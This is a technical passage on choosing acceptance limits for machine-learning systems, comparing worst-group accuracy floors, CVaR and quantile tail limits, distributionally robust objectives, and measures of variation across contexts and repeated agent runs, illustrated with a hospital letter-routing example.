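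Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) later used better clustering tools in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*. They described each image with a separate, general-purpose vision model, combined this description with the classifier's predictions, and clustered the images into 15 subgroups. On chest X-rays, they consistently found subgroups with accuracy below 60%, while most subgroups were near 90%. No group based on recorded facts such as age, sex and other illnesses had accuracy that low. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) likewise warns that clinically relevant failures do not always correspond to the information developers have.

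Some of these discoveries need careful interpretation. On images of skin lesions, Bissoto and colleagues found a subgroup of 721 benign and 17 malignant cases on which the classifier was only 5% accurate, so it must have called nearly all of the benign ones malignant. The classifier's predictions helped to form the subgroups, so this one may be largely a collection of false alarms rather than a kind of lesion that a doctor could recognise beforehand. There is some evidence against that reading. The skin subgroups lined up with visible features such as colour and area, and the method recovered the true subgroups in a separate test on X-rays with artificial marks added, where those subgroups were known.

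*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that training encourages a network to discard irrelevant variation, such as how a scanner was set up, so clusters built on the network's own features can miss failures caused by that variation. The separate vision model partly addresses this. Once a reviewer has confirmed a subgroup and can label it, the hospital can add it to the list and apply the floor to it. Exact labels may not be essential for training. In one experiment by Sagawa and colleagues, Group DRO kept most of its benefit when they replaced the relevant attribute with a related one and added four irrelevant ones.

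### Small groups

Naming more groups is a natural response to hidden subgroups, but it makes the minimum harder to estimate. Suppose a system is right on exactly 90% of letters of every kind. If the hospital divides 1,000 validation letters into 10 groups of 100, chance alone brings the lowest measured accuracy down to about 85% on average. With 40 groups of 25, the lowest falls to about 75%, so a floor of 80% would usually rule out the same system. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that common summaries of the gap between groups are too high for the same reason, and that developers who trust them may give up more accuracy than they need to.

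Benchmark designers have dealt with small groups in several ways. For CivilComments, *WILDS* tripled the size of the test set and left out comments about psychiatric or mental illness because there were too few of them. Accuracy on those comments seemed higher than elsewhere, so the omission probably did no harm. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) computes the score as the minimum over 16 overlapping groups, one for each pairing of eight identities with two labels, so a comment that mentions two identities counts towards both. Separating every combination of identities and label would instead give 512 groups.

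*Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) considers wildlife photographs grouped by camera location. Some locations have only a handful of images, so a single error can decide the worst-location score. The paper instead reports an average over the locations with at least 50 images. This is sensible for comparing methods, but it would be an odd rule for a hospital, because it removes protection from the groups the hospital knows least about.

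Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds images themselves, so they could avoid the difficulty of measuring accuracy on a small group by splitting each kind of bird equally between backgrounds in the validation and test sets. A validation set with the training mix would have held about 14 waterbirds on land, and each error would have lowered the measured accuracy for that group by about 7 percentage points.

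### Groups that no system handles well

A very hard group can also determine which system is chosen. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives an example with two groups and two candidate predictions, judged by squared error. In the steady group, the true value is always 0.1. In the noisy group, it is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so every prediction has an average loss of at least 0.25.

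| Prediction | Loss, steady group | Loss, noisy group | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The minimax objective selects 0.6, which improves performance by 0.03 in the group where no model can do well but reduces it by 0.21 in the group where a model could.

Agarwal and Zhang propose minimising the worst regret instead, where a candidate's regret in a group is its loss minus the lowest loss that any candidate achieves there. This selects 0.3. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) describes the subtraction as removing each group's intrinsic difficulty, which makes the groups easier to compare. Freni, Fries and colleagues (2025), in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*, prove that the guarantee over mixtures also holds for regret, so no mixture of the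 groups has a higher regret than the worst group. In the letter-routing example, the best accuracy is 98% on typed letters and 92% on handwritten ones. B falls short by 4 and 2 points and C by 6 and 0, so minimising the worst regret selects B, whereas the minimax objective selected C.

Agarwal and Zhang use a second example to show that minimising the worst regret can also lead to poor choices. One candidate has losses of 0.5 and 0.9 in two groups, and another has losses of 0.51 and 0.4 (the 0.51 stands for anything slightly above 0.5). A third has losses of 0 and 1, which makes the first group appear easy. The worst regrets are 0.5, 0.51 and 0.6, so the regret rule selects the first candidate. Compared with the second candidate, this reduces the loss in the first group by 0.01 but raises it in the second from 0.4 to 0.9. The plain minimax objective selects the second candidate, which they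 regard as arguably the right choice.

Regret is a fair measure of how well a developer has done with a hard problem, but a patient whose letter is lost is just as badly off if every other product would have lost it too. If no candidate handles a group well, a deployer therefore probably has reason to have staff keep handling that group's cases and to apply the floor to the other groups.

### Softer versions of the minimum

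In *Ranking & Reweighting Improves Group Distributional Robustness*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that judging a system only by its worst group discards information from the other groups, and that the worst group in validation may be nothing like the worst group after deployment. They instead use a weighted sum of the k highest group losses, adapted from discounted cumulative gain, a formula used for search engines. Groups are ranked from highest loss to lowest, and the loss in position i is divided by log₂(i + 1), so the first three weights are 1, 0.63 and 0.5.

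Suppose one system has error rates of 30%, 10% and 10% on three groups, and another has 28%, 27% and 26%. The second is two points better on minimum accuracy, but with k = 3 the rank-weighted error totals are 41 and 58, so the first is clearly better. Liu and colleagues also use ranks to set weights during training. With a cut-off at the tenth position, no group can count for more than 3.6 times its ordinary weight, whereas the exponential weights in Group DRO can concentrate almost entirely on one group.

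When there are hundreds of groups, a percentile is simpler. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) follows the *WILDS* convention for Amazon reviews, where the task is to predict a star rating and each reviewer is a group. The score is the 10th percentile of accuracy across reviewers, which nine reviewers in ten exceed. Liu and colleagues report both this percentile and the minimum for ordinarily trained models on three sets of reviews, with different reviewers in validation and test:

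| Reviews | 10th percentile, validation → test | Worst reviewer, validation → test |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 54.7% → 53.3% | 6.3% → 12.0% |
| IMDB | 43.1% → 42.9% | 15.6% → 15.0% |
| Yelp | 54.0% → 52.0% | 34.0% → 18.0% |

The 10th percentile moved by at most 2 points and the minimum by as much as 16, so a deployer who set a limit on the minimum for Yelp could have approved a system in validation and then found it far below the limit in use. The percentile suits groups that are interchangeable samples from a large population, such as reviewers or cameras, but much less so handwritten letters or ethnic groups, because each of those matters in its own right. A limit on the 10th percentile would allow a system to fail completely for about 133 of the 1,334 reviewers in the Amazon test set.

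## The case for limiting the tail of the loss distribution

Two common ways to limit the tail are to constrain a percentile of the losses over individual cases or to constrain their conditional value at risk (CVaR). Like a percentile over reviewers, a percentile over cases doesn't reflect how large the losses beyond it are, but CVaR does. Neither method needs group labels, so both suit a hospital that can measure how much each mistake matters but can't list in advance the kinds of letter that will cause trouble.

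### The quantile and CVaR

For a tail fraction α, the quantile, called value at risk in finance, is the smallest loss that at most a fraction α of cases exceed. With α = 0.10, it is the 90% quantile. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at α is the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases. A hospital that limits the quantile might require that at most one letter in ten takes longer than two days to reach the right clinic. If it limits CVaR, it might require that the slowest tenth of letters take at most four days on average.

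Suppose products X and Y each handle the same 100 letters, and the loss is the number of days a letter takes. With X, 95 letters take 1 day and 5 take 10 days. With Y, 90 letters take 1.5 days and 10 take 3 days.

| Measure | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.45 | 1.65 |
| 90% quantile | 1 | 1.5 |
| CVaR, α = 0.10 | 5.5 | 3 |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | 10 | 3 |

X has the lower average and 90% quantile, but Y has the lower CVaR. X's five late letters lie beyond the 90% quantile, so that quantile would still be 1 day even if they took a year. The 95% quantile is also 1 day for X, but the 96% quantile is 10 days. A quantile limit therefore catches failures only if they are more common than α, and the hospital may not know how common they are when it chooses α.

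The figure of 5.5 comes from splitting a tie, because X's worst ten letters are the five that took 10 days and any five of the 95 that took 1 day. Averaging only the losses above the quantile would give 10, and averaging those at or above it would give 1.45. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, avoided ties by assuming that losses vary continuously. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* later extended the theory to distributions with ties, which can occur in any finite validation set.

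Rockafellar and Uryasev also showed how to compute CVaR without finding the quantile first:

> CVaR_α(L) = min over t of { t + E[max(L − t, 0)]/α }

Here L is the loss, E is the average over cases and t is a trial threshold. Raising t slightly increases the first term by the same amount and reduces the second by that amount multiplied by the fraction of cases above t and divided by α. The expression therefore falls as long as more than a fraction α of cases exceed t, and stops falling at the quantile. For X with α = 0.10, the expression is 10 at t = 0.5, 5.5 at t = 1 and 6 at t = 2. The minimum is at the quantile, t = 1, and equals the CVaR, 5.5.

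A hospital choosing from a short list of finished products can compute CVaR by sorting the losses. The formula is more useful to a designer with a continuous range of options, who can optimise the design and t together. If each case's loss is convex in the design, this joint problem is also convex, and for portfolios judged on a finite set of scenarios it becomes a linear programme. The quantile is much harder to minimise because it can have many local minima. The formula also makes it easy to limit CVaR, since a design satisfies CVaR ≤ r if the expression is at most r for some value of t.

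Krokhmal, Palmquist and Uryasev (2002), in *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints*, used it to maximise expected return under CVaR limits and tested this on a portfolio of S&P 100 stocks. They note that limits at several levels can shape the whole distribution. The hospital could allow an average of four days for the slowest tenth of letters and an average of eight days for the slowest hundredth, which would admit Y and exclude X.

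Easy cases can weaken a CVaR limit, just as they weaken a limit on the overall failure rate. Adding 900 letters that take 1 day each to the original 100 lowers X's CVaR at α = 0.05 from 10 days to 1.9, although the same five letters still take 10 days each.

The choice between the measures matters much less when losses are normally distributed. With α = 0.05, the quantile is the mean plus 1.64 standard deviations, and CVaR is the mean plus 2.06 standard deviations. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that if losses are normal and the investor's minimum expected return is binding, minimising the variance, the quantile or CVaR gives the same portfolio. X's delays are far from normally distributed, as are most losses that are small in nearly every case and large in a few.

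### Coherence

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of risk should have, and called a measure with all four coherent. In terms of losses, the properties are:

- If one system's loss is never higher than another's, its risk is not higher either.
- Adding a fixed amount to every loss adds the same amount to the risk.
- Doubling every loss doubles the risk.
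- The risk of two losses added together is at most the sum of their separate risks.

CVaR has all four properties, but the quantile lacks the last one, subadditivity. Suppose one program reads the hospital's letters and another books the appointments. Each has a 4% chance of an outage on any day, independently of the other, and an outage takes up 100 hours of staff time. Each program's 95% quantile is 0, because the program has outages on fewer than 5% of days. The chance of at least one outage is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, so the 95% quantile of the combined loss is 100 hours, which is more than the sum of the two separate quantiles.

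With α = 0.05, each program's CVaR is 80 hours, because outages make up four-fifths of its tail. The combined CVaR is about 103 hours, well below the sum of 160. Because CVaR is subadditive, if the hospital sets a limit for each program, the combined CVaR can't exceed the sum of the limits, even if the two always fail together. Quantile limits don't offer this guarantee. For a hospital that buys a single product, the stronger reason to prefer CVaR is probably that a quantile doesn't reflect how large the losses beyond it are.

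### The worst subpopulation

CVaR also has a second definition, known as its dual. Give each of n cases a weight, so that the weights add up to 1 and none is greater than 1/(αn). To make the weighted average loss as large as possible, put the maximum weight on the worst case, then on the next worst, and continue until the weights add up to 1. If αn is a whole number, this happens after exactly αn cases, all with equal weight, so the result is their ordinary average:

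> CVaR_α(L) = max Σ w_i L_i, subject to Σ w_i = 1 and 0 ≤ w_i ≤ 1/(αn)

For X with α = 0.05, the greatest permitted weight is 0.2, and the five late letters take all of it.

CVaR is the highest average loss of any subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction α of the cases, as Duchi and Namkoong (2018) explain in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*. If a subpopulation's share is β, where β is at least α, its average loss gives each member a weight of 1/(βn). This is within the permitted maximum of 1/(αn), so the average cannot exceed CVaR. The worst fraction α of cases is itself such a subpopulation, and its average loss equals CVaR.

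This addresses the problem of hidden subgroups, because the limit covers any subgroup whose share of cases is at least α, even if nobody has identified it. In the earlier example, one doctor wrote 15% of the handwritten letters. If a tenth of all letters are handwritten, this doctor's letters make up 1.5% of the total, so α must be 0.015 or less for the limit to cover them. A limit of 3 days at α = 0.05 would allow a group with 1% of the letters to wait up to 15 days on average.

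The protection can also be stricter than necessary. The worst 5% of letters may have nothing in common except that the system handled them badly, and every real group may have a much lower average loss than those letters do. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) note in *Boosted CVaR Classification* that CVaR is a loose upper bound on the worst group's loss, and that the model with the lowest CVaR may not be the best for that group.

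Minimising CVaR is a form of DRO in which the set includes every distribution where no kind of case is more than 1/α times as common as in the data. At α = 0.05, a hospital that assumes its validation results are accurate can expect the average loss at a second hospital to stay within the CVaR limit, provided that no kind of letter is more than 20 times as common there. The limit may not hold if the second hospital has a kind of letter that was missing from the validation data.

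In one simplified case, minimising CVaR can approach the Group DRO solution without group labels. Duchi and Namkoong consider several populations with different centres and the same normally distributed scatter, and look for the single point with the lowest squared error. If the populations are the typed and handwritten letters of the earlier Group DRO example, the CVaR solution moves from the ordinary answer, 1.2, towards the minimax answer, 2, as α falls from 1 towards zero. Real groups seldom differ only in their centres, so the example illustrates the principle but may not predict what happens in practice.

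### Divergence balls and their radius

CVaR limits how much more common any one kind of case can become, while another approach limits the total departure from the observed distribution. Let w be the ratio of a case's probability under the new distribution to its probability under the observed one. The χ² divergence is ½E[(w − 1)²], and the ball of radius ρ contains every distribution whose divergence is at most ρ. The DRO objective is the highest average loss under any distribution in the ball.

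For a small ball, this objective has a simple form. Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the loss in the observed data. Because w averages 1, the new average loss is E[wL] = μ + E[(w − 1)(L − μ)]. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the last term to the product of the standard deviations of w and L, which is at most σ√(2ρ). The worst average loss is therefore

> μ + σ√(2ρ)

This is exact until the weights that would achieve it become negative for some cases. Beyond that point it is only an upper bound.

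The worst average is 1.45 + 1.96√(2ρ) for X and 1.65 + 0.45√(2ρ) for Y. The two are equal when ρ is about 0.009, and Y has the lower worst average at any larger radius. At the point of equality, the worst distribution for X raises the share of 10-day letters from 5% to 7.9%, and the worst distribution for Y raises the share of 3-day letters from 10% to 14%. A modest increase in the number of hard letters can therefore cancel X's advantage on the average.

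Larger balls need an exact formula, which Duchi and Namkoong give for a whole family of divergences. For χ² it is

> min over t of { t + √(1 + 2ρ) × √E[max(L − t, 0)²] }

It resembles the formula for CVaR, but squaring the excess over t gives the largest losses more influence.

The radius can serve two purposes, one of which is to correct for sampling error. Some researchers use it only for this, shrinking it in proportion to 1/n so that the worst average is an upper confidence bound on the true average. A radius of 1.35/n gives roughly a 95% bound. With 100 letters, the bounds are 1.77 days for X and 1.72 for Y, which favours Y. With 10,000 letters in the same proportions, they are 1.48 and 1.66, which favours X. With enough data, this method always picks the system with the lower true average.

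A fixed radius instead guards against future cases that differ from past ones. More validation data does not rule out such cases, so Y keeps its advantage however many letters the hospital collects. A hospital that wants this protection but uses a shrinking radius will gradually lose it.

Duchi and Namkoong regard the right choice of divergence and radius as an open question, but they suggest two practical ways to choose the radius. A developer can sort the training data by the value to be predicted, split it into five equal groups, hold out a fifth of each, and choose the radius that gives the lowest loss on the worst held-out group. Or the developer can tune the radius on a small dataset from a subpopulation known to do worse than average. Both methods worked well in their simulations but moderately reduced average performance, and neither guarantees protection against other shifts.

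A deployer will usually find CVaR's α easier to choose than the radius of a χ² ball, because α is the share of the smallest subpopulation worth protecting. The ball needs a radius of ½(1/α − 1) to contain every subpopulation with a share of at least α. For α = 0.05 the radius is 9.5, and few hospital boards could judge whether that is too large or too small. The ball is also not equivalent to CVaR, because it contains distributions that make a few cases much more than 20 times as common, while CVaR at this α allows at most 20 times.

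### Stochastic dominance

Y has a lower CVaR than X when α is below 0.6, the same CVaR at 0.6, and a higher one above 0.6. At α = 1 the tail contains every case, so CVaR equals the average loss.

One system has second-order stochastic dominance over another if its CVaR is no higher at any level and is lower at one or more levels. Suppose a third product, Z, takes 1.65 days for every letter. Y has the same average but a higher CVaR at every α below 1, so Z dominates Y, even though Z is slower on 90 of the 100 letters. Z does not dominate X, because X has a lower average.

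A standard result in expected utility theory is that the dominant system's expected harm is no higher than the other's if harm rises with the delay and each extra day does at least as much harm as the one before. People who disagree about α, or about how much worse a ten-day delay is than a three-day one, can therefore still agree to prefer Z to Y. Researchers have ranked language models by dominance for this reason.

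Dominance often leaves a choice open, as it does between X and Y. If harm is proportional to the delay, X is better. If harm is proportional to the square of the delay, Y is better, with an average harm of 2.93 compared with 5.95 for X. Someone who chooses systems by average loss could therefore choose Y without a tail limit, by using a loss that grows faster than the delay.

### When every loss is right or wrong

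CVaR is much less useful when each answer is simply right or wrong. Suppose that a system has an error rate of e. If e is below α, the worst fraction α of cases contains all of the errors and some correct answers, so its average loss is e/α. If e is α or more, the tail consists entirely of errors and its average loss is 1. Hence

> CVaR_α = min(e/α, 1)

With 0–1 loss, CVaR never falls as the error rate rises, so it cannot reverse a ranking by accuracy. In the letter-routing example, A has an error rate of 5.8% and B has 6.4%. Their CVaRs are 0.58 and 0.64 at α = 0.10, and both are 1 at α = 0.05. A's failures on handwriting do not show up at any value of α. Limiting CVaR to 0.5 at α = 0.10 is equivalent to requiring an error rate of at most 5%.

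Zhai and colleagues prove this for deterministic classifiers, which always give the same answer to the same input. They credit Hu and colleagues with an earlier proof that, for balls such as the χ² ball, the classifier with the fewest errors also minimises the objective. A deployer who has recorded only whether each answer was right or wrong should therefore use a worst-group limit, which draws on information missing from that record, or else record more about each case.

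The natural remedy is a graded loss, such as the number of days of delay, but the loss has to measure harm. Developers often use log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. A model that always answers "50–50" to a yes-or-no question has a log loss of 0.69 on every case. Another model gives 99% to the correct answer on 95 cases out of 100 and 1% on the other five. Its average log loss is only 0.24, but its CVaR at α = 0.05 is 4.6, so a developer who minimised CVaR would choose the first model, even though its answers contain no information.

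In *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning*, Curi, Levy and colleagues found that training binary classifiers directly with the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula led to nearly uniform predictions, with low CVaR and poor accuracy. A minimum accuracy requirement would exclude such a model.

A deployer can also make the loss graded by choosing a model at random for each case. Zhai and colleagues give an example with five classifiers, each 90% accurate, in which at least four are right on every case. If a randomly chosen classifier answers each case, half the cases have a 20% chance of an error and the rest have none. The error rate is still 10%, but if the loss on each case is its chance of an error, CVaR at α = 0.10 falls from 1 for any single classifier to 0.2.

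The hospital would still misroute one letter in ten, so its overall error rate would not improve. Randomness helps people who repeatedly send the same kind of letter. A doctor whose letters are always misrouted by one classifier would have one in five misrouted instead of all of them. Randomness also creates a new weakness, because someone who dislikes an answer can ask again and may get a different one. Zhai and colleagues mention a credit-card applicant who reapplies until the system approves them.

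They built such ensembles by training a series of models, each with more weight on the cases that earlier models had got wrong, and then choosing how often to use each one. On four datasets, including two of photographs of everyday objects and one of criminal records, the ensembles had much lower CVaR than a single ordinary model when α was small. This improvement reduced accuracy on the majority of cases. With 30 models, training took three to six times as long as usual.

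### Outliers and wrong labels

A graded loss makes the tail informative, but the tail may also contain many mislabelled examples. If 1% of the hospital's validation letters have the wrong destination on record, a good system will appear to fail on most of them. These letters have little effect on an ordinary error rate, but they could make up a fifth of the worst 5%. The hospital could then reject a product because its own staff recorded the wrong destinations.

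In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) studied how outliers affect training on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether people convicted of crimes will reoffend, using 5,049 training cases. Models trained with two robust methods, which minimise CVaR or the χ² objective, were less accurate than an ordinary model, both on average and on the worst of four demographic groups, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. The researchers then removed the 200 cases with the highest loss under ordinary training, retrained, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000. On the remaining data, both robust methods became stable and accurate. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels barely affected ordinary training but made the robust methods perform much worse.

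The flipped labels are the more convincing evidence, because the researchers knew those labels were wrong. The 1,000 cases they removed were a fifth of the data, and some were probably difficult cases with correct labels, which a tail objective is meant to protect.

Their remedy, DORO, discards a small fraction ε of the cases with the highest losses in each training batch and applies the robust objective to the rest. They tested it on COMPAS, on CelebA (photographs of faces, where the task is to recognise blond hair) and on CivilComments. The CVaR results, in per cent, were:

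| Dataset | Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Ordinary | 69.3 | 68.8 |
| COMPAS | CVaR | 68.5 | 68.2 |
| COMPAS | CVaR with DORO | 69.4 | 69.1 |
| CelebA | Ordinary | 95.0 | 53.9 |
| CelebA | CVaR | 82.8 | 66.4 |
| CelebA | CVaR with DORO | 92.9 | 72.2 |
| CivilComments | Ordinary | 92.0 | 64.6 |
| CivilComments | CVaR | 89.1 | 63.9 |
| CivilComments | CVaR with DORO | 90.5 | 68.0 |

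DORO improved on plain CVaR throughout, and on CelebA it recovered most of the average accuracy that CVaR lost. Its gains over ordinary training were tiny on COMPAS, and the confidence intervals for worst-group accuracy overlapped on CivilComments.

These results depended on group labels in the validation data. Zhai and colleagues used worst-group accuracy to choose the best version of each model and the values of α and ε. They also tried choosing the model with the lowest CVaR, with and without discarding outliers, and found neither method satisfactory. Deployers therefore may not be able to rely on a CVaR limit to find the system that treats hidden groups best. The best α was also hard to predict from the data. The smallest group in CelebA made up about 0.8% of the images, but DORO worked best with α at 0.25.

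DORO identifies outliers only by their high loss, so it can discard real disasters along with wrong labels. If the hospital discards the worst 5% of letters before comparing X and Y, all of X's 10-day delays disappear and X looks better on every measure. Zhai and colleagues prove an upper bound on the worst group's loss when the data contain outliers, but with ε = 0.01, α = 0.05 and losses the size of X's, the bound is at least 14.7 days, longer than any letter took.

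Developers discard cases automatically because they cannot inspect every batch, but a hospital that is only choosing a product can inspect the tail directly. With 1,000 validation letters and α = 0.05, its staff would have to check 50 letters for each product, correcting wrong labels and keeping real failures. They should also check a sample from outside the tail, because a wrong label that matches a product's mistake makes the mistake look like a success.

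## The case for limiting variation across contexts and repeated runs

A worst-group floor and a tail limit describe how a system did on one set of validation letters, usually from one hospital and with one run per letter. A deployer may also want to know how the system will do in another hospital, or if it processes the same letter again. The deployer can measure how much performance varies across the conditions available for testing, and limit that variation.

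### Three sources of variation

A system's performance can vary between contexts, such as hospitals. Cross-context variance is the variance of its average performance across those contexts. Performance can also vary between wordings of the same request, such as "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan", and between repeated runs, as when the system receives the same input twice and succeeds only once.

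Repeated runs on the same input differ mainly because language models choose their words partly at random. Developers control this randomness with a setting called temperature, but some variation remains even when it is set to zero. Rabanser and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to causes such as rounding in the computer's arithmetic and the number of other requests on the server.

Each source of variation needs its own test. Rabanser and colleagues tested variation across identical runs by repeating each task. To test the effect of wording, they had a language model write five paraphrases of each task, then divided accuracy on the paraphrases by accuracy on the original wording, capping the ratio at 1. They calculated a similar ratio after changing the names and date formats in the agent's tools.

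These ratios can hide changes on individual tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds on half its tasks only with the original wording and on the other half only when they are paraphrased. Its accuracy is 50% either way, so the ratio is 1, although success on every task depends on the wording. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) instead compares settings task by task. It uses McNemar's test, which checks whether more tasks changed in one direction than in the other, so a deployer should also look at how many changed in total.

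### Variation between contexts

Suppose a group of three hospitals is choosing between systems A and B from the letter-routing example. The first hospital receives only typed letters, and handwriting makes up 10% of letters at the second and 20% at the third. The error rates are:

| System | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0% | 5.8% | 9.6% | 5.8% | 3.1 points |
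| B | 6.0% | 6.4% | 6.8% | 6.4% | 0.3 points |

A has the better average, but only B meets a limit of 1 point on the standard deviation. The group could apply this limit without knowing that handwriting causes the difference, whereas a worst-group floor would work only if somebody had named handwriting in advance.

Supporters of limiting variation argue that steady performance across the hospitals already tested is the best available sign of how a system will perform in a new one. At a fourth hospital where half the letters are handwritten, A would misroute 21% of them and B 8%.

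Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, turned this idea into a training objective called V-REx:

> minimise β Var(R₁, …, R_m) + Σ R_e

Here R_e is the average loss in context e, m is the number of contexts, and β sets the weight on variation. If the hospitals used this objective to choose between the finished systems, and measured errors in percentage points, they would choose B at any β above about 0.19.

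V-REx is a simpler version of a minimax method. Group DRO, applied to contexts, protects against every mixture of them, but no mixture of these three hospitals has more than 20% handwriting. The minimax method also allows negative weights. A weight of 3 on the third hospital and −1 on each of the others represents a hospital with 50% handwriting, and the same weights give error rates of 21% for A and 8% for B. As the weights become more negative, the worst combination depends more on differences between contexts, so minimising it pushes the losses towards equality. Krueger and colleagues found V-REx's variance penalty more stable and effective than the minimax method.

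Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green, illustrates the case for limiting variation. The task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9. The digit's shape gives the right answer 75% of the time in every context. Its colour gives the right answer 80% of the time in one training context and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test context. In training, a classifier that uses only colour is therefore more accurate than one that uses only shape, both on average and in its worst context. The only warning sign during training is that the colour classifier's accuracy differs between the two contexts.

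Ordinary training reached 17.1% accuracy in the test context and V-REx reached 68.7%, compared with 73.0% for a model trained on grey digits. Krueger and colleagues tuned some of the methods in this comparison on the test context, which a deployer could not do. They also tested V-REx on four datasets from DomainBed, a suite of tests in new contexts, tuning it using only the training contexts, and it scored within a point of ordinary training on all four. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, objected that V-REx lacked theoretical support and proposed a slightly different penalty.

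### How the contexts were sampled

Krueger and colleagues assume that the differences between training contexts are representative of later differences, although the later ones may be larger. If colour had matched the label 85% of the time in both training contexts, the colour classifier would have been equally accurate in both and would still have failed the test. Hospitals that all use the same referral form would likewise learn nothing about how well a system works with a different form.

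Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, make the assumption explicit by treating each context as an independent draw from one distribution, such as a distribution over the hospitals that might adopt a system. They then minimise a quantile of the average loss across contexts. As a limit, this might read "an error rate of at most 8% in nine hospitals out of ten". (Their α is the share of contexts covered, so their 0.9 corresponds to a tail fraction of 0.10 here.)

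If losses across contexts are normally distributed, their 90% quantile is the mean plus 1.28 standard deviations. A higher quantile puts more weight on the standard deviation, just as a larger β does in V-REx.

Estimating a quantile well requires many contexts. If contexts are independent draws and there are no ties, the chance that the next one is worse than all n already tested is 1/(n + 1). After three hospitals that chance is one in four, so three are too few to estimate the 90% quantile well. Eastwood and colleagues smooth the observed losses into a curve whose tail extends past the worst loss observed, but with few contexts the length of that tail depends heavily on the smoothing rule. They considered quantile comparisons meaningless on datasets with only four or six contexts.

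For a proper comparison they used wildlife photographs, with 243 cameras for training and 48 others for testing. The losses across the test cameras were:

| Training method | Mean | Median | 90% quantile | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| Group DRO | 1.73 | 1.65 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
| Minimise 90% quantile | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| Minimise 99% quantile | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

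Minimising a high quantile improved even the mean. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that this may be because 48 cameras is a small sample, or because the test cameras were harder than the training cameras and so came from a different distribution. If the second explanation is right, the method's guarantee would not apply, since it depends on both sets coming from the same distribution. On a dataset of molecules, ordinary training had the lowest mean loss, but minimising the 99% quantile reduced the loss in the worst context from 16.04 to 7.16.

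### Variation between runs

An agent that issues refunds might approve a request in only three of five runs, even though the customer's circumstances and the company's policy are the same each time. Rabanser and colleagues point out that treating customers in the same situation differently could damage the company's reputation and expose it to legal claims.

Researchers use two measures of this kind of variation. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) defines the older one, pass^k, as the chance that an agent succeeds in all k independent attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. If p is the agent's success rate on a task, pass^k is the average of p^k over tasks. Rabanser and colleagues use outcome consistency, which is the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always or never solves it, and 0 if the agent solves it half the time.

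Suppose agent J has a 90% chance of success on every task, while agent M always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the other 10%.

| Measure | J | M |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| pass^8 | 43% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1 |
| At least one success in 8 attempts | almost 100% | 90% |

The two agents make equally many mistakes, but M's are easier to manage. Once the company finds the tasks that M cannot do, it can give them to staff and let M handle the rest without error, whereas dividing the tasks this way would not help with J.

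Despite its advantage, M is worse for some customers, because it fails the same people every time. Since (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), outcome consistency falls as the variance within tasks rises. The variance within tasks and the variance of success rates between tasks add up to a total (0.09 for both agents) that depends only on the average success rate. At a given average, an agent can therefore become more consistent only by concentrating its failures on particular tasks. If those tasks belong to one kind of customer, the company also needs a worst-group floor.

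Estimates of both measures can be too high when there are few runs. Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k from n runs, c of them successful, as C(c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. This is the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only successes. With nine successes in ten runs and k = 8, it is 0.2. Raising the observed success rate of 0.9 to the eighth power gives 0.43, but estimates made that way are too high on average because p⁸ is a convex function of p. Outcome consistency has a similar bias. Measured from five runs per task, J's would average about 0.71 instead of 0.64.

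In 2024 the language model gpt-4o succeeded on about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks in one attempt, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task, was below 25%. If the model had been equally likely to succeed on every task, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have solved some tasks nearly every time. Some failures may be due to the customer's wording rather than variation in the agent's own behaviour, because another language model plays the customer and words its messages differently in each run.

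More recent models can still differ much more in consistency than in average performance. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 models 20 attempts at each of 507 simulated business tasks. Claude Opus 5 averaged 66.5% and Kimi-K3 57.4%, a gap of 9 points, but Claude Opus 5 succeeded in all 20 attempts on 47.5% of tasks and Kimi-K3 on only 17.6%, a gap of 30 points.

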